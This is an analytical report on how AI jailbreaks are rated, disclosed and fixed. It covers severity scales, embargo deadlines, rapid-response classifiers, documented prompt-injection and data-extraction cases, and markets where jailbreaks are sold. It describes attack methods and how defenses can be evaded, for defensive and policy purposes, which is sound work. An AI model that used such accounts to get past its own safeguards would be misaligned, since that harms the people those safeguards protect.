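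Adding the scores can hide one very bad result. Suppose a jailbreak works on a single program, takes weeks of expert prompting, and is known only to the finder and the developer, but reveals an unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of servers. Three of its four scores would be at or near zero, even though the result is an emergency. Anthropic therefore lets reviewers raise the calculated level but never lower it.

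It allows reviewers to raise a level for a new and critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They may also raise the level if the developer does not expect to have a fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed findings. The list is not exhaustive, so reviewers have considerable discretion.

Chema Alonso, who welcomed Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme, also sees a use for the scale in research. In El lado del mal, he points out that many jailbreak papers measure success only against standard sets of forbidden prompts. These tests measure how often a model answers, but not whether the answers would help an attacker.

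### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the scale depends on timing. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used by a great many Java programs. It let an attacker run code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021 after several years in the software.

Anthropic imagines three cases in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The attacker gains a way into an enormous number of servers, so the capability gain is high and Anthropic rates the jailbreak as more severe. If the technique finds only this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, but reviewers could still raise the level because the flaw is new, critical and in widely used software.

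In the third case, someone jailbreaks a current model and gets the same answer. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however easy it is to find or use.

A server that still runs the old version of Log4j is as vulnerable to Log4Shell as it was in 2021, but the rating covers only what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options. That is the right thing to measure when deciding whether to withdraw a model. Withdrawing the model would not protect that server, because the attacker could use a free scanner instead.

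By the same reasoning, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison tests are right. Anthropic proposed the scale after the suspension, and the scale's first step matches the company's main argument against the suspension. That does not make the step wrong, since Anthropic had answered Pliny's claim partly on the same grounds and capability gain is a common concern in discussions of AI misuse.

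A government could still reasonably worry about a jailbreak that unlocked nothing dangerous. Aviation authorities investigate near misses because the same failure could kill people next time. A harmless jailbreak may similarly be evidence that a more dangerous one exists, which the CJS scale does not measure. Anthropic argues that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled a model over each one would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument against automatic recalls, but it does not rule out a quick investigation of what else the same technique can unlock.

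### How the baseline moves

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, so a jailbreak's rating falls as other models improve, which can happen within months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, CAISI reported in late September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, could fully automate exploits at a level similar to Claude Mythos.

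Anthropic's own tests gave similar results. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos, a difference that could be due to chance. On an internal test of a more specific kind of exploit, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other popular open-weight models never succeeded.

In July, a jailbreak that gave attackers Mythos-level help with exploits would have been a large capability gain. By October, a developer could argue for a much lower score by pointing out that anyone can download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards. The developer might be right, although many attackers lack the computing power to run GLM-5.3 themselves. A rating should include its date and the models used for comparison. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a low rating means that a model is safe or only that its competitors are equally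 dangerous.

Suppose Leila's universal jailbreak from the earlier example works on Aster's, Birch's and Cedar's models. Aster could say the jailbreak adds little because attackers can get the same help from Birch's model, and Birch could say the same about Cedar's. All three developers might score it low, even though fixing all three models would remove the capability from the market. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic said other models could find the vulnerabilities without any jailbreak, which is a much stronger comparison. Developers could prevent the circular argument by agreeing to count only the help available from other models with working safeguards and from open-weight models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

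*Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rubric from 0DIN, which handles AI vulnerability reports, takes the opposite approach and scores a jailbreak higher when more vendors and models share the weakness. Scores run from 0 to 10, with 25% based on the share of vendors affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on how easily the tactic adapts to other forbidden subjects, and 30% on how closely the output matches the forbidden content. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models scores 6.95. An otherwise identical jailbreak that affected all of them would score 8.4.

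A jailbreak that works on every company's models could therefore score high under 0DIN's rubric and low under Anthropic's. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding how many companies to warn, and Anthropic's for deciding whether one model has made attackers more dangerous.

### The conflict of interest in self-grading

A developer that grades a jailbreak of its own model has reason to prefer a low score, which can reduce the finder's reward, justify a slower fix and make bad publicity or government action less likely. The finder has the opposite incentive, and a rival company that reports a jailbreak may benefit from making it look severe.

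The developer assigns the four scores that set the minimum CJS level, so a jailbreak could still be underrated even though reviewers can only raise the level. The most important score, capability gain, depends heavily on which models the developer tests and how.

Suppose Fable 5 finds a vulnerability in nine of ten attempts and a weaker model finds it in one of 20. A developer could truthfully say that both models can find it. But if an attacker ran each model once on 1,000 similar programs, Fable 5 would find about 900 vulnerabilities and the weaker model about 50. The attacker could run the weaker model 20 times on each program and find about 640 of the vulnerabilities, at a higher cost and with more false alarms to sort through.

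The testers also know where the vulnerability is. If they give a weaker model only the relevant file, its task is much easier than searching an entire codebase. Anthropic may have avoided these problems, but it would need to publish its methods to show that it did.

Resilient Cyber compares developers' control of the scale to some software vendors' practice of maintaining their own vulnerability scores. It would prefer that the work merge with an effort at an independent standards organization. Its first choice is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a broader scale under development at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. The article's writer is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' control but not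 remove it. Techzine is more suspicious and sees the scale as part of an attempt by Anthropic to write rules for the whole industry.

Outside testing can reduce the dependence on developers' own claims. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports that it ran the same attacks under the same conditions against four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. Until then, it says, developers had usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. The leaderboard measures how easily models fail rather than how serious an individual reported jailbreak is, but a similar arrangement could grade individual reports. An outside laboratory would choose the comparison models, give each the same number of attempts and publish the success rates. This would be a stronger check than the right of appeal that Barton-Cooper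 and Gleave want, because without outside testing an appeal would rest on the developer's data.

### Lower scores for secret jailbreaks

The CJS scale rates confidential jailbreaks as less serious. This is reasonable because attackers cannot immediately use a technique they do not have, but it means a jailbreak's level depends on how discreet its finder has been as well as on what the jailbreak can do.

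If a developer based payments on CJS levels, it could penalize careful researchers. Suppose two people find equally powerful jailbreaks, and one reports hers privately while the other posts his online before reporting it. His would score higher for discoverability and might reach a higher level. The developer could correct for this by ignoring discoverability when setting rewards, or by refusing to pay for jailbreaks the finder has already published.

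A low discoverability score can also give the developer false confidence. The developer knows that one trusted person has the technique, but not how many other people have found it and said nothing. Because duplicate reports of software flaws are rising so quickly, a score of zero seems too optimistic for any technique that did not take months of specialist work to find.

CVSS handles this better by separating a flaw's basic severity from the current threat, such as whether working attack code is available. A developer could publish one score for what a jailbreak makes possible and another for how soon attackers are likely to use it. The first score could guide payment, and both together could determine the deadline for a fix.

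### What a technical score leaves out

A jailbreak's danger also depends on where the model is used. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's live systems. The same technique might make the chatbot say something embarrassing and make the other model delete a database. A developer grading the jailbreak may not know about either deployment.

Software security has had the same problem with CVSS. Many organizations used its basic scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although those scores do not show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the vulnerable machine is reachable from the internet. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision process that considers such facts. Resilient Cyber expects most companies to skip this extra work for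 jailbreaks, as they did for software flaws. Those companies could then use the developer's score to make decisions it was never suited for.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari's *Explained* describes it as a common method for measuring attempts to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but does not confirm that Anthropic helped write it.

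The forum also uses four measures, each scored from 0 to 3, and a baseline that moves as other models and tools improve. The severity category covers capability gain and scope, and the likelihood category covers ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Because the categories are separate, a developer could base a reward on severity alone, although the final rating combines both.

Some definitions have changed. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It gets the lowest score for ease of discovery if finding the technique would require a great deal of money, privileged access or specialized infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware, this score depends on the resources an attacker needs, and its account doesn't mention lowering the score when the finder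 keeps the technique secret.

Outsiders may find the top score for capability gain hard to check. A jailbreak gets this score when the jailbroken model performs about as well as a version without safeguards, and usually only the developer and its chosen partners can run that version. For Fable 5, the closest comparison is Mythos 5, which most researchers cannot use.

A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and the forum says developers should handle such cases through their ordinary policies and existing security ratings. Amazon's finding might fall into this group. If so, Anthropic would still have had to deal with it, but the rating would not have supported a recall.

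Neither scale is ready to be used in a dispute. The forum is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on its framework before then, and in late November Anthropic still described its own scale as an early draft. No US agency appears to have adopted either one or said what rating would justify another suspension. The government has no more of a public standard for deciding whether to restrict a model over a jailbreak than it had in June.

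### Grading biological jailbreaks

Neither Anthropic nor the Frontier Model Forum appears to have published a comparable scale for biology. The closest public rubric is probably 0DIN's. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes modules for subjects including chemical and biological threats and genetic manipulation. Each module gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content a model produces, and this score helps determine the 0-to-10 score that 0DIN uses to sort reports.

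This compares answers consistently, but it doesn't measure capability gain. An answer might contain many of the expected technical details and still fail in a laboratory because one step is wrong, or it might repeat what is already in a textbook. A short answer that solves the one problem a skilled scientist is stuck on could be extremely dangerous and still get a low score for content.

The comparison with existing tools is also much harder in biology. Anthropic could ask eight other models for the exploit demonstration in the Amazon report and see whether they produced it. But nobody can responsibly check a pathogen recipe by making the pathogen, so graders have to rely on expert judgment or experiments with harmless substitutes. A detailed rubric could also be hazardous, because an attacker might learn from it which steps are hardest.

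Developers could still publish the general criteria, the graders' qualifications and the share of reports that reach each level, and give the sensitive details only to an outside panel.

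## Whether flaws can be fixed before they are published

Once a finder and a developer agree that a flaw is serious, they have to decide how long to keep it secret. This embargo protects people only if the developer uses the time to fix the flaw.

### The dispute over patching jailbreaks

Google doesn't treat jailbreaks as reportable vulnerabilities, partly because it thinks fixing them takes long-term work. OpenAI has made a similar argument about misinformation, writing in a policy quoted by Piao and colleagues that a solution "usually requires significant research and a broader approach".

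Google asks users to report bad answers inside the product instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found two routes. Users can label an answer as unsafe with a thumbs-down button, but they receive no acknowledgement. They can also submit a legal complaint form, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Neither route has a place to describe the technique, which a developer would most need to know to block it.

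Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. This may be compatible with Google's position, because the two sides seem to mean different things by a fix. Nobody knows how to make a model resist every jailbreak, and Google is probably right that this will take years. But for an embargo to succeed, the developer only has to block the reported technique and its close variants before the finder publishes.

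Piao and colleagues point out that researchers consider both modern computers and language models too complex to make completely secure. Software companies still patch individual flaws in their products.

### The rapid-response experiments

The reply closely matches the findings of Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, who tested how well a defense could adapt after seeing very few attacks. (MATS, where Barton-Cooper works, helped fund the lead author, and staff at Gleave's FAR.AI helped with computing.)

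The team applied each of six known jailbreaking strategies to 100 harmful requests. It gave the defense as few as one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. In the most successful version, the team used these imitations and a set of harmless questions to retrain a guard, a classifier that screens each prompt.

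After one example of each strategy, the retrained guard cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategy by 99.6%. For altered versions that the guard had not seen, the reduction was 93.6%. These figures are averages over GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. The guard refused only slightly more harmless questions than before. Without the imitations, about 12% of all test attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

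These results are impressive for a single example, but a persistent attacker could still get through. If an altered attack worked half the time before the update, a 93.6% reduction would leave it working 3.2% of the time, and 100 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers also wrote the altered versions themselves, whereas a real attacker would keep changing the attack until something worked.

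Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defense works may design attacks to get around it. They also assume that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards. Their method suits misuse that takes many conversations, since the developer can intervene partway through. They warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer could cause great harm.

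### Later tests

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) examined how long such a defense lasts. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, but 5.5% nine months later because people had moved on to newer techniques.

Weekly retraining largely solved the problem, reducing the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% over the whole period, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless queries. The detector labelled each week's new prompts itself and learned from those labels without human review. Retraining worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. The detector still missed entirely new kinds of attack, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers were not trying to evade it.

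*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes another guard that learns from new attacks. Across a series of attack types, the guard reached its best performance after a median of two update steps, though more complex types took up to 38. An update step is a round of computation, so a finder can't use these figures to work out how many days to wait.

None of the three experiments measured how long a company takes to fix a jailbreak, which includes reading the report, reproducing the jailbreak and checking that the new classifier doesn't block too many harmless prompts. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a service that handled 100 million harmless prompts a day would wrongly block 100,000 of them. Still, the experiments are good evidence that not every jailbreak takes years of research to fix. Anthropic trained its classifier against the technique in the Amazon report in less than three weeks, counting from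 the government's directive to the return of Fable 5.

Piet and colleagues explain that a developer can update a separate classifier to detect new jailbreaks far more often than it can retrain a large model. Retraining is slow and expensive, so a model's built-in refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Flaws that a classifier cannot catch may have to wait for the next model.

### How often other people find the same flaw

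An embargo is harder to justify if attackers are likely to find the flaw before it ends. Two well-known estimates of this risk for software, both from 2017, differ widely.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 2,600 software vulnerabilities and found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. For both products, over 60% of the repeat reports came within a month of the original, so at least 6% of Chrome flaws and 13% of Android flaws had a second finder in that time.

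In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. They estimated that other people discover and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. CyberScoop reported a figure of 0.87% over 90 days, a common embargo period.

The collections differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Many people search Chrome and Android for bugs because Google pays for them, while the owners of a private stockpile may choose flaws that others are unlikely to find. Ablon and Bogart could also count only rediscoveries that someone made public. Their estimate is better read as a minimum, because it would leave out a criminal who found the same flaw and kept it secret.

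Both estimates predate language models that can search code for flaws. In March 2026, a participant in the Linux kernel's security list wrote that it was receiving between five and ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier (wtarreau, 2026, *Significant raise of reports*). Most of the new reports were correct. Duplicates, which the list had not seen before, were arriving daily. *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) quotes a Red Hat employee who had seen several groups use language models to find the same flaw while it was under embargo.

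Some maintainers have largely stopped trying to keep AI-found bugs secret. New Linux kernel documentation requires people to report these bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. This makes sense if anyone who runs the same tool on the same code will find the same bugs.

Nobody appears to have published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks. The rate is probably high for jailbreaks that combine public techniques, since FAR.AI found many of them in the weaker models it tested. It may be much lower for a jailbreak that took a specialist months to develop.

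### Whether publication speeds up repairs

The usual argument for publishing early is that it forces the vendor to act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publication made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if a vendor's steady daily chance of finishing a patch rose from 1% to 2.5%, the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40.

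A later reanalysis gives the finding little support. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) used the team's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. Contrary to the finding, published flaws stayed unpatched for longer in the raw figures. The blogger suggested that finders tend to report the most severe flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, he concluded that patches took about 35% longer when the flaw was private (about 90% longer for minor flaws but only 13% for severe ones).

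The blogger calls the model's fit very poor. He may also have misread the direction of the effect. A positive coefficient in this type of model normally means patches arrive sooner, and the average effect he calculates for private reporting is positive. The original paper is better evidence, but it concerns software from more than 20 years ago, and it measures the effect of publishing a flaw rather than threatening to publish it.

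### A simple model of the choice

The expected harm from a flaw is roughly the number of misuses per day multiplied by the days until the fix. Let *m* be the number of misuses per day once the technique is public, and let *q* be the average chance that attackers already have it while it is secret. The developer needs *P* days to fix the flaw if the technique is published immediately and *S* days if everyone keeps it secret.

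- Harm from immediate publication = *m* × *P*
- Harm from secrecy until the fix = *q* × *m* × *S*

Secrecy does less harm when *q*, the probability that attackers already have the technique, is below *P*/*S*. If publication makes repairs two and a half times as fast, as Arora and colleagues' result might suggest, that threshold is 40%.

The numbers in the table are invented. In this example, a public technique is misused 10 times a day, and a fix comes 20 days after immediate publication, except in the last row, where there is no fix for a year.

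| Situation | Chance attackers already have it | Days to fix under secrecy | Misuses with immediate publication | Misuses with secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent developer, obscure flaw | 10% | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Diligent developer, break-even point | 40% | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Diligent developer, easily found flaw | 60% | 50 | 200 | 300 |
| Slow developer, obscure flaw | 10% | 250 | 200 | 250 |
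| No fix for a year | 10% | 365 | 3,650 | 365 |

Secrecy stops being worthwhile if the flaw is easy to find or the developer is slow to fix it. For the obscure flaw, that happens once the fix takes more than 200 days.

The model probably overstates the harm from secrecy, because it assumes a few attackers with a secret technique misuse it as often as the whole public would. It also leaves out people who could protect themselves if they knew about the flaw. It counts every misuse equally, which is unsuitable for weapons advice, where one success could matter more than thousands of lesser misuses.

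### Adding a deadline

A deadline is meant to preserve most of the benefit of secrecy while keeping some pressure on the developer. Suppose the finder of the obscure flaw sets a limit of 45 days. If the developer fixes the flaw on day 30, the expected harm is 30 misuses. If the developer misses the deadline, the expected harm is 245 misuses, with 45 during the embargo and 200 in the 20 days between publication and the fix.

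With these numbers, the deadline is better than immediate publication if the developer has at least a 21% chance of meeting it. For the slow developer, it is always better than open-ended secrecy, since 245 is less than 250. But if a diligent developer would have finished in 50 days anyway, the deadline reduces harm only if it has at least a 91% chance of producing the earlier fix. A strict deadline is therefore most useful when the finder has reason to distrust the developer.

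On day 45, keeping the flaw secret for another 10 days would lead to 10 expected misuses, while publishing it would lead to 200, so extending the deadline looks right for almost any developer that is close to finishing a fix. But if finders always extend, developers will learn to ignore deadlines. A reasonable compromise is to extend only when the developer can show a working fix in testing and name a release date.

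The finder can also avoid much of the danger by publishing a general account without the technique. Suppose this raises the chance that attackers have the technique from 10% to 15%, because they now know where to look. Suppose the publicity also gets the slow developer to finish the fix in 100 days instead of 250. The expected harm falls from 250 misuses to 150. Publishing the general account would still be worthwhile unless it raised that chance above 25%.

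The same reasoning suggests that finders should often withhold a working jailbreak even after a fix. If a new classifier stops 93.6% of altered attacks, publishing the prompt would still allow 0.64 misuses a day in this example. That isn't much better than the one misuse a day during the embargo, and the misuse could continue for as long as the model is in use.

### What happened in documented cases

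No public database records how long AI flaws take to fix. The best available evidence is a few cases that researchers or coordinators have described, and these may not be typical.

| Case | Report | Response and fix | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible text encodings in several companies' language systems | Date unclear | Little response; most providers made no fix at the time | June 2021 |
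| Training data extracted from ChatGPT | August 30, 2023 | ChatGPT flagged the published prompt by early December; the memorized text remained in the model | November 28, 2023, after 90 days |
| Part of a production model extracted | Before March 2024 | OpenAI approved the test; OpenAI and Google changed their services before publication | March 2024 |
| ChatGPT-4o jailbreak | December 16, 2024, through CERT/CC | OpenAI mitigated it before publication | January 30, 2025, after 45 days |
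| Prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Microsoft fixed it in May | June 2025, after about five months |
| Prompt injection in ChatGPT's research agent | June 18, 2025 | Fix in early August; OpenAI confirmed it on September 3 | September 18, 2025, after 92 days |
| Universal jailbreak of an xAI model | October 2025 | Automated reply; no known fix | General account only, August 3, 2026 |

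The oldest cases are useful mainly as history. Nicholas Boucher and his co-authors found that characters invisible to a human reader could change how commercial language systems interpreted a text. The flaw affected several companies, and none of them was responsible for the whole problem. Piao and colleagues cite the weak response as an example of how disclosure can fail. Many more AI companies now have reporting rules, and 65% of the policies that mention AI commit to a response time, compared with 31% of those that don't. But a company can meet that commitment without fixing the flaw.

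In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities made ChatGPT reproduce text it had memorized in training, including people's contact details. They gave OpenAI the usual 90 days before publishing, and distinguished between blocking the prompt they had used and fixing the underlying weakness. OpenAI could block the prompt quickly, but it couldn't easily remove memorized text from a finished model. A longer embargo would have done little to change that, while publishing the attack warned other developers to check their training data.

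The 2024 extraction was easier to address. A team that included some of the same researchers recovered one layer from each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using information that the company's programming interface returned to any customer. OpenAI and Google could limit that information without retraining their models. The team asked for OpenAI's approval before extracting the data and deleted it afterwards.

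Repair times can vary a lot for similar flaws, such as the two prompt injections in 2025 that could leak private information to an attacker. OpenAI appears to have fixed the flaw in its research agent in under two months, well within the usual 90 days. Microsoft reportedly tried a fix for Copilot in April, then found related problems and needed until May. Aim Labs, the security firm that found the Copilot flaw, waited to publish, but under a strict 90-day deadline it would have published while customers were still exposed.

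Barton-Cooper's report to xAI is the clearest failure, and the company faced no deadline. About ten months later, he and Gleave published a general account that named the developer and described the kind of output. If he had told xAI at the outset that he would publish such an account after, say, 60 days, the company would have had more reason to answer, and attackers would have learned very little from it.

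### Which flaws suit a fixed deadline

A fixed deadline works best when one developer can repair the flaw centrally and outsiders can check the fix. Ordinary bugs in hosted products and most prompt injections fit this description. For these, 90 days seems generous if other people are likely to find the flaw with AI tools, although the Copilot case is a reason to allow a short extension for a developer that is making visible progress.

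A disclosure deadline also suits many jailbreaks of hosted models. The rapid-response experiments suggest that a developer can train a first defense quickly, so a limit of 45 to 60 days leaves time for testing. Transluce's 60-day limit is at the upper end of that range. The developer should have to show that the fix stops new versions of the attack as well as the reported prompt, because otherwise it could meet the deadline by blocking that prompt alone.

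Someone who finds a jailbreak that unlocks serious help with CBRN weapons can set a fixed date for notifying governments and publishing a general account of it, because those steps put pressure on the developer without helping an attacker much. They should not set a date for publishing the working prompt, because even a 1% chance that the flaw is still unfixed by then is too much risk.

Fixing memorized data, bias or a tendency to encourage delusions may require changing the model itself, which a developer may not be able to do before its next release, so a deadline based on the repair would be arbitrary. If the finding would not help an attacker, the researcher can publish as soon as the evidence is sound, perhaps after giving the developer a week or two to check the facts. If the finding would expose someone's personal data, the researcher should permanently withhold that data but still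 describe the weakness.

Repair deadlines work least well for open-weight models, because no fix can reach every copy. A researcher who finds a flaw can still give the companies hosting the model a few weeks' notice, then publish whatever would not help someone exploit the flaw on a private copy.

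## How gray-area bounty programmes can damage a researcher's standing

Some researchers sell the flaws they find to third parties instead of reporting them to the developer. Third parties have bought software exploits for decades, and a few organizations now buy jailbreaks too. A sale may bring money the developer would not have paid, but it can also damage the seller's standing with developers, employers and other researchers.

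A gray-area bounty programme pays for flaws but lacks something that an ordinary bug bounty provides, or leaves it unclear. Four things may be missing:

- authorization from the company whose system the researcher tests
- a promise to notify that company
- a known and lawful use of the finding by the buyer
- freedom for the researcher to speak about the work afterwards

A programme that lacks one of these may still be legitimate. Some official programmes restrict what participants can say, as Anthropic does with the NDA for its biology bounty. Authorization matters more for hosted AI models than for most software, because the tests run on the developer's servers rather than the researcher's own device.

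### Exploit brokers

An exploit broker buys working attacks on software and resells them. Crowdfense (2018), one of the better-known brokers, announced that it had paid out $4.5 million in the first two months of its public programme and said the demand came from law enforcement and intelligence organizations. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* lists its later prices as $5 million to $7 million for an attack on iPhones and up to $3 million for one on the Chrome browser.

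A broker in this market normally doesn't tell the vendor about the flaw, because a patch would make the exploit worthless. The researcher may know what kind of customer the broker serves, but she usually cannot find out which one bought her work or how they use it.

A researcher who sells an exploit to a broker may also lose the right to discuss it. The broker Netragard (2010) required exclusivity and took ownership of the exploit and any information related to it. These terms are 16 years old and other brokers' contracts may differ, but buyers still have reason to want exclusivity, since an exploit loses value once someone else describes it.

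Some buyers of software flaws notify the vendor. The Zero Day Initiative, which the security business TrendAI runs, promises in its *Disclosure Policy* to tell the vendor promptly, and may send protective filters to its own customers at the same time. Netragard, which competes for the same exploits, has said it is unclear how quickly such middlemen notify vendors, and that they charge customers far more than the $500 to $5,000 they typically pay a researcher.

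### Mozilla's 0DIN

Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, pays up to $15,000 for flaws in widely used AI models and applications, under terms it updated on October 2, 2026. The top reward is for extracting a closed model's weights. An ordinary jailbreak earns $500 to $1,000, according to 0DIN's *Program Scope*, which lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, among others.

A researcher can first send a short abstract, and 0DIN replies within three business days with a likely price range. If she submits the full report, 0DIN tries to validate it within two weeks, and she must keep the details confidential in the meantime. Once they agree on a contract, 0DIN tries to contact the developer and gives them an overview of the flaw. The developer can then ask for the full report.

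0DIN's main weakness is authorization. Mozilla promises not to sue people for research done under the bounty for its own products, but a company's safe harbor binds only that company, so Mozilla's promise doesn't bind OpenAI or Anthropic. A researcher who jailbreaks Claude for 0DIN therefore breaks Anthropic's usage policy unless Anthropic has approved the work.

0DIN promises to contact the developer, which is a clear advantage over a typical broker. However, the promise applies only once there is a contract, so the developer may hear nothing for two or three weeks, and 0DIN makes no such promise about reports it doesn't buy. 0DIN also requires flaws to be unreported, which creates an awkward incentive for researchers who believe in coordinated disclosure, because they may lose the bounty if they warn the developer first.

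0DIN's *Bug Bounty* page makes the buyer's use fairly clear. It offers customers protection for AI systems and intelligence on emerging threats, which is a lawful and mainly defensive business. But the terms don't specify which customers might see a jailbreak before publication.

How soon a researcher can speak about a flaw depends on whether it is in an application or a model. For an application flaw, 0DIN gives a responsive developer up to 120 days to fix it before publishing. For a model flaw, 0DIN waits until it decides, in its "sole discretion", that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. A researcher under contract has to stay silent until then, which could be a very long time if a jailbreak keeps working. 0DIN credits her when it publishes, unless she prefers to be anonymous.

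### Contests and private sales

In a public jailbreak contest, the sponsor's identity matters most. In August 2025, OpenAI opened a $500,000 red-teaming challenge when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). Because OpenAI ran the contest on its own models, entrants had permission to test them and OpenAI received the findings directly. It also said it would publish a report and a data set based on the validated findings. If a contest offers prizes for jailbreaking another company's hosted model, entrants need to know whether that company has agreed to the testing.

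Private sales between strangers offer the fewest assurances. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* covers a study by Open Measures, which monitors online threats. People discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram.

| Programme | Tested company's authorization | Notice to the developer | Buyer's use | Freedom to speak |
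|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit broker such as Crowdfense | Often unnecessary if the researcher owns the device | Normally none | Policing and intelligence; final customer usually unknown | Usually very little |
| ZDI | Often unnecessary if the researcher owns the device | Prompt | Vendor fixes and protection for customers | Normally after a public advisory |
| 0DIN | None from the companies tested | Attempted after a contract | Protection and threat intelligence | After 0DIN publishes; no deadline for model flaws |
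| OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge | Yes | Immediate | Finding weaknesses in its own models | OpenAI planned to publish validated findings |
| Sale on Telegram | None | None | Unknown | No contract, but the seller may not want to admit the sale |

### How a sale can hurt the seller

A researcher may lose her good-faith status if she sells to the wrong buyer. HackerOne, like the US Justice Department, expects her to use her results primarily to promote security. She fails this test if she sells a jailbreak to someone who plans to attack people with it. If she sells to 0DIN, she can reasonably argue that the sale helps defenders. If she doesn't know what the buyer will do with the jailbreak, she will have trouble showing that she acted in good faith.

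A careless email can do similar damage. HackerOne treats it as extortion to demand a reward in exchange for information about a flaw, to threaten to go to the press if no bounty is offered, or to hint at further flaws that the researcher will reveal only after payment. Any of these can get a researcher banned from the whole platform. Someone used to selling to brokers, who usually negotiate a price before they get the details, could easily write this kind of email to a developer without meaning it as a threat.

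Developers can also ban a researcher from their models. A researcher who reports directly to the developer can use her report as evidence of what she was doing, but one who sells her finding may have no such evidence until the buyer passes it on, and a broker may never do so.

Some of the most useful access now depends on vetting. OpenAI vets applicants to its biology bounty, and a separate programme gives approved defenders a specialized cyber model. An applicant who has made an undisclosed sale could face awkward questions, and one whose best work is secret may look inexperienced. For a 2026 hacking contest, the Zero Day Initiative requires entrants to have earned at least $15,000 from its programme, with up to ten exceptions. Work sold to another buyer doesn't count towards that total.

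Employers have to decide whether to trust a new hire with unreleased models or customers' data. If a candidate says she has sold exploits but can't name the buyers, the employer has to rely on her word. Colleagues may also worry that she will sell something they tell her in confidence. Brokers are aware of the problem. *Shaping The Future of the 0Day Market*, a 2021 presentation by Crowdfense's director, Zapparoli Manzoni, lists reducing "legal, operative and reputational risks" among the company's goals.

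### Four cases from outside AI

None of the best-documented cases of damaged trust involves an AI model, and only one involves a broker.

In 2016, two men used stolen credentials to download data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers, then demanded a six-figure payment. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme and had them sign NDAs that falsely stated they had taken no data. Both men pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to commit extortion. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

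The Uber case shows that a bounty payment and an NDA do not turn a crime into research. It doesn't show that a questionable programme can ruin an honest researcher, because the two men involved were extortionists from the start. A researcher should refuse to sign a contract that misstates what she did, even if the company wrote it.

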